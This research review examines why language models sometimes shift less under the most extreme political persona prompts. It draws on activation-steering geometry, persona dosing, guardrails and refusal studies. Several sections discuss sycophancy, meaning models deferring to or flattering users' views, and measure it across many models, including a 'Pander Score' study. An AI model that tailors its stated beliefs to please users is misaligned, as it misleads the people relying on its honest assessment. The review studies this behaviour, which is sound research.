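Measured trait expression does fall under strong steering, but incoherence may explain much of the drop. Incoherent text can't express kindness or vanity very well, whatever internal state produced it. The peak therefore doesn't show that strong steering weakened the model's internal disposition towards the trait or moved the model back towards its normal behaviour.

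Bas and Novak also compared steering with telling the model in a prompt whom to play. Average coherence was 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompts. Steering matched prompts on personality traits (90.8 with steering, 87.9 with prompts) but did far worse on public figures (51.4 with steering, 89.1 with prompts). A political persona has elements of both, since it combines a general outlook with specific doctrines, and its response curve could differ from a steering curve for that reason alone.

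### Leaving the manifold

Activations from ordinary text seem to occupy only a small part of the space of possible activations. Researchers often picture this part as a thin, curved surface, or manifold. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that strong steering fails because it pushes activations off the manifold, where the later layers can't decode them properly.

They separate preference from utility by comparing the probabilities of two matched answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Preference is the log-odds of one answer against the other. Utility depends on their total probability, since a model that has stopped writing sensible reviews will give both a low probability. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the positive review from 6% to 0.3% and that of the negative review from 2% to 0.01%. The odds in favour of the positive review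 rise from 3:1 to 30:1, but the model becomes far less likely to write either one.

In experiments on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference typically rose almost linearly at low steering strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and declined as steering got stronger in either direction.

To explain both curves, Xu and colleagues introduce a validity function, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well the later layers can decode the steered state. For positive strengths, it is

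D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which the steered state meets the manifold, L sets the distance over which validity declines, and p sets how steeply it declines. Utility depends on validity alone. Preference depends on the push multiplied by validity:

preference = (a × m + c) × D(m) + b

Here a measures how well the steering vector lines up with the preference, and b and c are constants.

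The formula doesn't always produce a downturn. With m₀, b and c at zero, a at 1 and L at 100, two values of p give these results:

| Strength m | Validity, p = 0.5 | Preference, p = 0.5 | Validity, p = 1 | Preference, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 8.9 | 0.20 | 4.0 |

When p is 0.5, preference approaches 10 and never falls. When p is larger, preference peaks at an intensity of √(L / (2p − 1)), which is 10 when p is 1, and then falls. Like discounting, the off-manifold account is therefore compatible with either saturation or reversal, so a reversal alone does little to confirm it.

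The formula fits most of the measured curves with R² above 0.95. But it has nine adjustable parameters when fitted to both positive and negative strengths, and Xu and colleagues infer validity from the shape of the curves instead of measuring the distance to the manifold. The fit therefore supports the formula as a description of steering more than it supports the geometric explanation.

Other experiments support the geometry more directly. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) estimated the shortest route between pairs of activations through the region real activations occupy. These routes differed in length from straight lines for all four concepts they examined, including power-seeking, which suggests the region is curved. Their method of steering along curves usually worked better than straight-line steering in two small models.

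*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a fitted curve changed the answers smoothly and in order, while steering in a straight line produced outputs far from the normal pattern. The damage therefore seems to depend on whether the change in the model's state follows the curve, since a large change is not harmful in itself.

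### Words can peak while the idea keeps rising

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) found another source of non-monotonic curves in a simplified language model. They proved that as steering towards a concept gets stronger, the probability of most individual tokens rises and then falls. The probability of the target concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

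The reason is competition between tokens. In the model, steering multiplies a token's probability by e^(m × g), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The number g is larger for tokens more typical of the target concept. In this invented example, g is 0 for "however", 1 for "fairness" and 2 for "expropriation".

| Strength m | "however" | "fairness" | "expropriation" | Both left-wing words |
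|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 34% | 75% |
| 4 | 1% | 14% | 85% | 99% |

"Fairness" peaks because "expropriation" overtakes it, while the output as a whole keeps moving left. The same could happen with answer labels. If "strongly agree" replaced "agree" on a left-wing statement, the probability of "agree" would fall while the political score rose. This kind of peak can't explain why the scores themselves fell under the radical leftist persona.

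Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on 11 language models. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of individual tokens often peaked, while the share of answers that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions occurred at strengths where punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated. They also proved that at extremely high strengths the output stops depending on the prompt, because the steering vector outweighs everything else in the activations.

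Their S-shaped curves seem to conflict with the peak that Bas and Novak found. One experiment was scored only on whether a concept was present, while the other graded its expression from 0 to 100. A partly incoherent answer about despair can still count as expressing depression, but it would probably get a low grade. The strengths aren't comparable either, so one experiment may have gone further past the point of breakdown than the other.

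### How much of the range is within reach

*Persona Dosing* measures the portion of a trait's scale that steering can reach while the text stays coherent. The researchers trained a controller that takes a description of a trait as input and adjusts the model's activations in three small steps. Unlike a fixed vector, the adjustment depends on the model's current state.

The researchers measured trait scores at various strengths on ten questions, then used the results to choose strengths that should give average scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. They tested the chosen strengths on ten other questions. With seven traits and four target scores, there were 28 requests for each model.

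| Model | Requests within reach | Also coherent | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 of 28 | 19 | 6.1 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 of 28 | 20 | 6.2 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14 of 28 | 13 | 4.7 points |

"Coherent" means an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100. The average errors cover only the requests within reach, so Gemma's low error doesn't mean it is the easiest model to control.

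The strength needed to reach a target can rise sharply near the edge of the range, as it did for apathy in Llama. The controller needed a strength of 0.36 for a target of 20, 0.77 for 40 and 2.86 for 60. Going from 40 to 60 took about five times as much extra strength as going from 20 to 40, and it lowered coherence from 84.8 to 73.5. The controller could not reach a target of 80.

The controller could only add to a trait, so it could not reach targets below the model's normal score, just as it could not reach those above its upper limit. The results provide little evidence about reversals because the researchers fitted the scores with isotonic regression, which smooths out any local fall.

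With coherence at 75 or above, the usual steering vector could raise Qwen's score for evil only to 3.3, while the trained controller raised the same model's score to 71.5. How far a model can be steered before it becomes incoherent therefore depends heavily on the steering method, and researchers can't treat the limit of one vector as the limit of the model's trained range.

### From steered activations to prompts

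Four claims would have to hold for undecodable states to explain the retreat under the radical leftist persona:

1. The model represents economic ideology roughly as a direction in its activations.
2. The radical persona moves the activations further in that direction than the milder persona does.
3. This takes them outside the region that the later layers can decode.
4. Outside that region, the model gives valid answers that are less left-wing.

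There is good evidence for a left–right direction in the activations of small open models. Nobody has measured whether the radical persona moves activations further along such a direction in the seven commercial models, because Bućan and colleagues could see only the models' answers.

Prompts may not act like a steering vector. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt's effect as a form of steering and finds that popular steering methods imitate it poorly. A method that varied the steering strength from token to token did better, but it still couldn't match prompts for complex instructions, which a single direction could not represent. A persona of up to 250 words with a whole political doctrine could well be such an instruction.

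The claim that the radical persona leaves the decodable region has the least support. Steering changes the activations directly, whereas a prompt changes them through the model's normal processing. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under practical assumptions that almost surely no prompt can exactly reproduce a steered internal state. A breakdown under steering therefore does not prove that some prompt would cause the same breakdown.

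The theorem concerns exact matches, so a strange enough prompt might still produce states that the later layers handle badly. The leftist persona isn't an obvious candidate, because it is fluent English about ideas with a long literature. Prompts and steering can have similar effects on behaviour without producing the same states, and Bigelow and colleagues treat both as ways to change the odds that a model expresses a concept.

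The models' answers don't suggest a breakdown either. Under the radical leftist persona, they chose "neutral" only 1.92% of the time, compared with 37.93% at baseline. Across the experiment, only 10 of the 63,700 answers were still missing or unusable after one retry. Strong steering, by contrast, tends to ruin the text while weakening the trait.

Forced-choice labels could hide some damage, though, because a model needs very little coherence to return a label. If damaged states made a model pick among the five labels at random, a fifth of those picks would be "neutral", so a neutral rate of 1.92% allows up to about 9.6% of the answers to be random. Random answers average 50 on the political scale, and that many could lower a score of 93 by about 4 points, which is as large as some of the retreats may have been.

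Asking the models to explain each answer in a few sentences would be a simple check. Incoherent explanations at level 3 would support the idea of damaged states, while clear ones would count against it.

### Models agree more as personas intensify

Bućan and colleagues report more evidence for a trained range. As the personas became more intense, the models' patterns of shifts across statements became more alike. The average rank correlation between models was 0.34 to 0.46 at level 1, depending on the direction, and 0.66 to 0.81 at level 3.

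Under the hardline authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three-quarters of the statements. When Bućan and colleagues shuffled each model's shifts 2,000 times, the average correlation rarely exceeded 0.05, so chance can't explain the agreement.

In their view, this is what we should expect on a trained-range account, because models trained on similar text in similar ways should have similar limits and give similar answers when pushed towards them. The rising agreement is also evidence that intense personas don't mainly make answers random, since random answers would make the models agree less.

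But models with no limits would show the same pattern. Suppose seven models could play any persona perfectly, and each was given the same description of a hardline authoritarian. That description would settle most of their answers, whereas a vague, moderate persona would leave more room for interpretation. Once the models all give the same answers, their shifts can differ only because their baselines differ, and the baselines of the models tested were fairly similar.

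Agreement between models also rose for the right-wing, libertarian and authoritarian personas, for which Bućan and colleagues report no non-monotonic pattern. Rising agreement is therefore an unreliable sign that a model has reached the point where more intense prompting backfires or has less effect. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could come from shared training text, a common skill at following instructions, similar post-training, or training some models on the outputs of others.

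### Personas that combine two positions

The last evidence comes from two pilot experiments in which each persona took a strong position on two axes at once. The first experiment combined economics with government, and the second combined economics with society. The first had four personas, including the Vanguard Collectivist, who is left-wing and authoritarian, and the Sovereign Individualist, who is right-wing and libertarian. In both experiments, each model answered the questionnaire five times for each persona.

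Bućan and colleagues plotted each model's four average positions on a square with one axis for each topic, joined them into a four-sided shape, and measured the share of the square it covered. Coverage ranged from 12.8% to 38.7% for economics and government, and from 10.6% to 32.9% for economics and society.

These percentages make the range look narrower than it is, because coverage shrinks quickly when a model falls short on both axes. A model that reached the requested 20 or 80 on each axis would cover only 36% of the square. Coverage of 10.6% is still narrow, since it corresponds to a square whose corners are only about 16 points from the centre on each axis.

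The models fell into the same two groups in both pilots. Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi covered between 23% and 39%, while Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini covered between 10% and 16%. All four models in the first group retreated on economics under the radical leftist, but only Gemini did in the second. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a narrow trained range caused the retreat, though seven models are too few to settle the matter.

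Models also came closer to familiar combinations of views than to unusual ones. All seven came closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the left-traditional and right-progressive ones, by 5.8 to 12.9 points. On economics and government, six of the seven came closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners than to the other two, while Grok showed almost no difference. This fits a trained range defined as the positions common in the training text, where some views regularly appear together.

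The questionnaire could produce the same pattern by itself, because some of its statements count on several axes. For example, a quiz might have three equally weighted statements, with one counting only towards economics, one only towards society, and one towards both. Agreeing with the third would make the score both more left-wing and more progressive.

A perfectly played left-wing progressive strongly agrees with all three statements and scores (100, 100). A left-wing traditionalist can't score (100, 0), because agreeing or disagreeing with the third statement moves one score towards its target and the other away. A neutral answer to it gives (75, 25). If the two right-wing personas behave the same way, a flawless role-player covers only half of the square and seems to favour the familiar corners.

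The real questionnaire has 70 statements, and Bućan and colleagues say that their pilots can't separate the effects of its built-in links from limits in the models. Someone could at least use its published weights to calculate how close any set of answers could come to each corner. If no set of answers could reach the left-traditional corner, part of the gap would come from the questionnaire rather than the models.

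All the models took the same quiz, yet some covered three times as much of the square as others, so linked axes can't fully explain the results. Some of that difference must come from how the models handle personas with two demands, though each persona again had only one wording.

### An experiment on open weights

Researchers would need access to a model's activations to determine whether undecodable states cause the retreat. Kimi K2 is a natural choice because it retreated under the radical leftist persona and its weights are publicly available. They would first have to show that it also retreats with several other persona texts.

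They would then need a direction for economics alone. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns separate vectors for different political dimensions from pairs of opposing statements, which helps keep economic views apart from social ones. The pairs should include revolutionary as well as reformist statements, so that the direction covers the personas' positions.

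For each persona, the researchers would record the activations just before the model answers. They would measure how far left these are in the economic direction, and how far they are from the activations that ordinary political text produces. Three results would point to different causes:

| Economic position of the activations at level 3 | Distance from ordinary activations | Likely cause of the retreat |
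|---|---|---|
| Further left than at level 2 | Much larger | The later layers can't decode the state |
| Further left than at level 2 | About the same | Something in the later layers, such as a guardrail, holds the answers back |
| Less far left than at level 2 | About the same | The model has formed a milder or different idea of the persona |

A large distance could still be a side effect, so the first result would need a further test. The researchers could move the level 3 activations back towards the ordinary region without changing their economic position. If the answers then became more left-wing, the distance probably caused the retreat.

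They could also keep the level 2 persona and add a small amount of the economic vector, using statements extreme enough that the answers could still move further left on the scale. If the answers moved further left than under the level 3 persona and the explanations stayed coherent, this would show that the model can decode a more left-wing state than the radical prompt produced.

If the model seemed to have a milder idea of the persona, its training text could be the cause. To test this, the researchers could train a copy of the model on essays by and interviews with committed revolutionaries, without any questionnaire answers. They should start from a version without post-training, because otherwise the extra training might weaken a guardrail as well as fill a gap in the model's knowledge. If that version retreated and the retrained copy did not, a lack of revolutionary text would be the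 best explanation.

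## Whether a reversal rules out sycophancy

Models might adopt the politics of their prompts because training has taught them to agree with people. Bućan and colleagues think the retreat under the radical leftist persona counts against this explanation, because a model that simply mirrored its prompt would become more extreme whenever the prompt did. Their argument has three premises:

1. A purely sycophantic model gives whatever answers the prompt asks for.
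2. A more extreme prompt asks for more extreme answers, so a purely sycophantic model should shift further.
3. Some models shifted less under the most extreme prompt.

If all three are true, sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. The model could still be very sycophantic but have a guardrail that acts only on the most intense prompts. Bućan and colleagues reject only "pure" sycophancy and accept that a large shift may still come from a learned habit of agreeing.

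The claim that some models shifted less is statistically weak, because chance alone could produce smaller shifts in five of seven models. The other two premises would be doubtful even if the smaller shifts were certain.

### Following an instruction or pleasing a user

Sycophancy is a response to the user's view, but nobody in these conversations claims to hold the persona's views. The system prompt assigns those views to the model, and playing an assigned role isn't the same as agreeing with whoever assigned it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that researchers tend to call adapting to a user's opinion "sycophancy" and adapting to an assigned persona "steerability."

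In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) tested whether this distinction affects the answers. They used 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, a German quiz that compares voters' answers with the parties' own. Six older commercial models answered "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". The prompt either began "I am" and introduced the user as a leading politician, or began "You are" and gave the model that politician's role. The two prompts produced almost the same answers.

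An earlier version of the paper, *GermanPartiesQA* (2024), gives the full scores for ChatGPT-3.5. The scores measure how closely the model's answers matched those of the politician's own party, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Politician's party | No politician | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| SPD (social democrats) | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
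| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| CDU/CSU (conservatives) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |

The average gain was 8.9 points with "I am" and 8.6 with "You are". Some of the individual gaps are too large to be random variation between runs, but they don't consistently favour either wording.

Batzner and colleagues conclude that "persona-based steerability" is a better name for these shifts than sycophancy. But the models may have treated "I am" as an invitation to role-play, or they may have deferred to the prompt in both conditions, and either could explain the similarity. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can't determine a model's intent.

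A stronger test puts a persona and a user in the same prompt. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models short news items based on 450 policy dilemmas and asked for an opinion of up to 200 words. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, rated each reply from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The prompt could describe the user's political identity, include the user's opinion, or both. Five of the models also answered while playing an assigned persona.

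The choice of persona explained 11% to 25% of the variance in these five models' positions. But whether a model had a persona at all explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user's identity or opinion shifted its position. The effects of the persona and the user were mostly additive, which suggests that playing a role and accommodating a user are at least partly separate processes.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) offers a way to decide when following an instruction counts as sycophancy. They measured how closely 18 models' expressed belief in factual claims followed the user's, on a log-odds scale. A score of 20 means the model's belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. Among current flagship models, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted,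 scores ranged from 17 to 70.

Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the model should have questioned the claim, for example because the user's goals depended on its truth. A political persona would not meet this condition. Nothing in the questionnaire depends on whether all wealth is theft, and a model that stopped to dispute it would be doing the task badly. By this standard, a persona experiment provides little evidence about sycophancy, whether or not the response curve turns down.

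### Separating the user from the message

A model may also have good reasons to move towards a user's view. Shapira and colleagues found that user pressure and evidence act partly through the same parts of a model, so a shift alone doesn't show which caused it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, address this by asking for a probability in three conditions: with no outside opinion in the prompt, with a prediction from an unnamed third party, and with the same prediction from the user. They treat any extra shift in the last condition as sycophancy, because only the source of the prediction has changed.

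The political personas have no such control. Researchers could add one by presenting the level 2 and level 3 leftist texts as the model's role ("You believe..."), as the user's view ("I believe...") and as a stranger's view ("Someone believes..."). If only the role version produced a retreat, the cause would probably be how models play the revolutionary. If only the user version did, the retreat would reflect how models respond to users, which would make it much more relevant to sycophancy.

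Uncertainty is another reason to give way. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, estimated how settled seven models' answers were by asking each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times. They summarised the spread of answers as entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.88 if its answers split 70–30 between two options. The researchers then suggested a new, wrong option and asked the model to keep its choice or switch.

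On economics questions, the models switched answers in an average of 10.1% of cases when entropy (H) was 0 and 37.6% when it was higher. On medical diagnosis, the rates were 29.0% and 39.6%. Guo and colleagues call only the switches at zero entropy pure sycophancy. That label may still be too broad, because there can be good reason to reconsider an answer even if a model has repeated it 100 times. But the difference in rates shows that a count of all switches includes some due to uncertainty as well as some due to deference.

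The same check is possible for the political answers, because each model completed the questionnaire ten times without a persona. If a model's reversal under the radical persona occurred mainly on statements it had always answered the same way without a persona, its usual views might be causing the reversal.

### How accurate role-play could lower a score

Someone with a radical doctrine does not always score high on a questionnaire. A revolutionary, for example, may reject a tax on the rich because it leaves wealth in private hands. A more extreme prompt is therefore not necessarily a request for more extreme answers.

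Another invented example is the statement "A higher minimum wage is the best way to make the economy fair." A moderate leftist might strongly agree. A revolutionary who wants to abolish wage labour might strongly disagree, because a higher wage still leaves the employer in charge. On the questionnaire, that answer would count as strongly right-wing.

A few statements like this could lower the whole score. Suppose 20 statements count equally towards the economic score, and +2 is the strongest left-wing answer. The milder persona gives 17 answers of +2 and three of +1, for a total of 37 out of 40 and a position of 50 × (1 + 37/40) = 96.25. The revolutionary persona raises the three +1 answers to +2 but strongly rejects two reformist statements, each scored −2. Its total is 32, which gives a position of 50 × (1 + 32/40) = 90.

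The score falls by 6.25 points even though the model plays both personas perfectly. A purely sycophantic model's score would fall by the same amount if it mirrored the revolutionary's beliefs. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because nobody has shown that the real questionnaire contains enough such statements or that the models rejected them.

The statement weights and individual answers that Bućan and colleagues released make a direct test possible:

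1. People who know socialist doctrine, but haven't seen the models' answers, mark the statements that the revolutionary in the persona text would plausibly reject.
2. For each statement, a researcher subtracts a model's average answer at level 2 from its average at level 3 and multiplies the difference by the economic weight.
3. The researcher compares the total loss on the marked statements with the loss on the rest.

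If accurate role-play caused the reversal, most of the loss should come from the marked statements, and many answers should switch sides. If the loss instead came from calls for collective ownership, which the revolutionary supports, this explanation would fail.

A switch to "disagree" wouldn't be enough to rule out sycophancy, because models can reject a proposal for reasons other than ideology. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Grok voted yes in only 3 of 48 Swiss referendums and Mistral in 8. The study attributes this to an aversion to change, since the no votes did not follow a consistent ideology. Researchers should also ask the models to explain their answers. "This reform leaves the employer in charge" would support accurate role-play, while "this reform goes too far" would suggest that the model had stopped playing the role.

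The topic of each statement could also help. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare and government spending, but between the two parties on taxes. If the losses were concentrated on taxes, including on statements the revolutionary should support, that would suggest a pull towards the models' usual opinions.

### Accommodation to users can also reverse

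Even when a model responds to a real user, it doesn't always shift further for a more extreme user. Fu and colleagues described users with nine voter types from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Faith and Flag Conservatives are furthest to the right, followed by Committed Conservatives. Six of the 13 models shifted less to the right for the Faith and Flag user than for the Committed Conservative, by 1.2 to 4.0 points on the 20-point scale.

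In these models, the Faith and Flag description seemed to trigger a more detached style. Replies described the news item as aimed at this group instead of adopting the group's point of view. The pattern also appeared when the user stated an opinion.

This evidence is limited because the two descriptions differ in more than how far right they are, and there is only one description of each type. Six of 13 is also about what we would expect if the two types had equal effects on average, although falls of several points are unlikely to be noise when each average covers hundreds of replies. GPT-5 mini provides another example of a reversal. It changed fewer moral verdicts for a user who sounded certain than for one who sounded fairly confident.

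The sycophancy that researchers measure in real models could still contribute to a reversal. If a model that becomes detached no longer counts as purely sycophantic, then pure sycophancy rises with intensity by definition, and a reversal rules out only an idealised model.

Sycophancy doesn't seem to be a single trait. Of the 13 models Fu and colleagues tested, Kimi K2.5 responded most strongly to the user's identity, yet it moved against the user's stated opinions. Across all the models, the rank correlation between sensitivity to identity and sensitivity to opinion was −0.76. Predicting the shape of a response curve from sycophancy therefore requires specifying what the model is mirroring.

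### Refusals and neutral answers

If sycophancy or role-play pushes a model to the left, a guardrail might hold it back at the extreme. Refusals and hedging would be the most visible signs of this, but Bućan and colleagues found little of either. Under the radical leftist persona, the seven models answered "neutral" 1.92% of the time, compared with 37.93% at baseline.

This comparison shows that the persona made the models commit to a side, but the retreat happened between levels 2 and 3, so the neutral rate at level 2 matters more. Even if that rate was zero, the effect of neutral answers on the retreat would be small. Changing 1.92% of the weighted answers from the strongest left-wing option to neutral lowers the position by 50 × 0.0192, or about 1 point. Neutral answers could explain a larger fall only if they were concentrated in one or two models or in the economic statements. They are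 probably more common on social questions, because the persona takes no side on those.

Counting neutral answers can reveal hedging. In the German experiment, a neutral answer earned half a point when a party had taken a side. With no politician in the prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the Greens fell from 63.4% to 27.0% when Batzner and colleagues counted only exact matches. Command R+ rarely chose "neutral", and its score fell only from 70.0% to 61.8%.

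Forced choice might have hidden refusals by giving the models no way to decline. Bućan and colleagues therefore ran a small pilot in which the system prompt explicitly allowed DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 to refuse any statement. They ran the radical leftist, radical libertarian and hardline authoritarian personas twice each. DeepSeek refused 5 of 420 times (1.19%). One refusal came under the authoritarian persona and four under the other two combined, so DeepSeek refused at most 4 of 140 times as the radical leftist.

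The pilot is good evidence that DeepSeek would answer, but weaker evidence about the retreat, which DeepSeek did not show. Running the same test on GPT-5 or Kimi K2 would be more useful.

A general guardrail against extreme politics also fits poorly with the results for the other personas. Under the hardline authoritarian persona, the models chose "neutral" less than 1% of the time and moved most of the way towards authority. If a guardrail caused the retreat, it would have to act on revolutionary economics but allow a persona that describes control as salvation.

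Post-training could still limit a model's answers by making it choose "agree" instead of "strongly agree" on radical proposals, which would lower the score without producing a refusal or a neutral answer. The published answers could show whether the strongest labels became rarer between levels 2 and 3, and on which statements, but not whether post-training was the cause. Debevc and colleagues had the same problem explaining why their open models reached some ideological positions more easily than others. They suggest that the harder positions may be rare in the training data, or that post-training and safety tuning may have altered them.

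### When a refusal reflects a lack of ability

More refusals wouldn't have proved that a guardrail was active either. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, argues that some models refuse political roles because they lack the internal representations needed to play them.

Kabir compared two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B. Each responded to 126 political statements as itself, as a liberal and as a conservative. In each role, the models were given liberal arguments, conservative arguments or no arguments. The assigned role affected the answers more than the arguments did. Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social topics, while Gemma usually complied. Steering the models' activations in a conservative direction similarly made Gemma's answers more conservative, but mostly made Llama refuse more often.

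To look for the cause, Kabir used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that each ideally correspond to a recognisable concept. On average, a statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When Kabir switched off 71 of Gemma's most prominent political features, Gemma's refusal rate rose sharply on most topics.

The experiment shows that damaging a model's political features can produce refusals without any added safety training. It doesn't establish that this is why Llama refuses. Switching off features may have harmed other abilities, and Kabir reports that the altered Gemma sometimes failed to follow instructions. The number of features found also depends on the autoencoder, and Llama's was trained on the version of the model without instruction training. *The Neutral Mask* found a clear partisan direction in the same Llama model.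 A guardrail would also be expected to cause refusals on contentious social topics.

The seven commercial models hardly ever refused, so a lack of ability would have to show up in the answers they gave. For example, they might answer as a more familiar kind of leftist instead of the revolutionary. But extreme roles aren't necessarily harder to play than moderate ones. When Batzner and colleagues asked models to state the official positions of German parties, the models did especially badly on the two big centrist ones. A radical party's answers may be easier to guess because more of them follow from its doctrine. Asking the models to explain the revolutionary's doctrine before they answer would help show whether they know it.

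### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A model could play the revolutionary accurately on some statements and trigger a guardrail on others, so the most useful predictions are about which answers change. The table also includes the explanations based on discounting, the trained range and the limits of the scale.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What researchers have checked |
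|---|---|---|
| Pure mirroring | More extreme personas never lower the score, provided the score measures what the persona believes | Five of seven models scored lower, but chance could produce this, and nobody has tested the proviso |
| Accurate role-play | Losses come from reformist statements, and people playing the revolutionary show the same fall | Neither prediction, though the answers needed for the first are public |
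| Open refusal | Models refuse more under radical personas when the prompt allows it | DeepSeek refused 5 of 420 times, but it did not retreat |
| Hedging | Neutral answers become more common at level 3 than at level 2 | They were much rarer at level 3 than at baseline; Bućan and colleagues report no comparison with level 2 |
| Quiet trained limit | The strongest labels become rarer on radical statements, and a version without post-training shows no fall | Neither prediction |
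| Lack of ability | Models describe the doctrine poorly, and training on revolutionary texts removes the fall | Neither prediction; Kabir's evidence concerns refusals in two small models |
| Undecodable internal states | Explanations become incoherent, and activations move far from those of ordinary text | Neither prediction for these personas |
| Discounting | The peak moves outwards when the source is more credible | Not for language models; the similar shares of distance covered to the left and right fit it poorly |
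| Ceiling effect | The curve flattens, and more extreme statements reveal further movement | The models ended close to the left-wing end, but nobody has tried a longer scale |
| Odd wording in one persona | Other texts of the same intensity produce no fall | Not checked, because each level had one text |
| Random variation | The fall disappears when the same model repeats the same prompts | The count of five can't rule it out; the ten released runs per level allow a test for each model |
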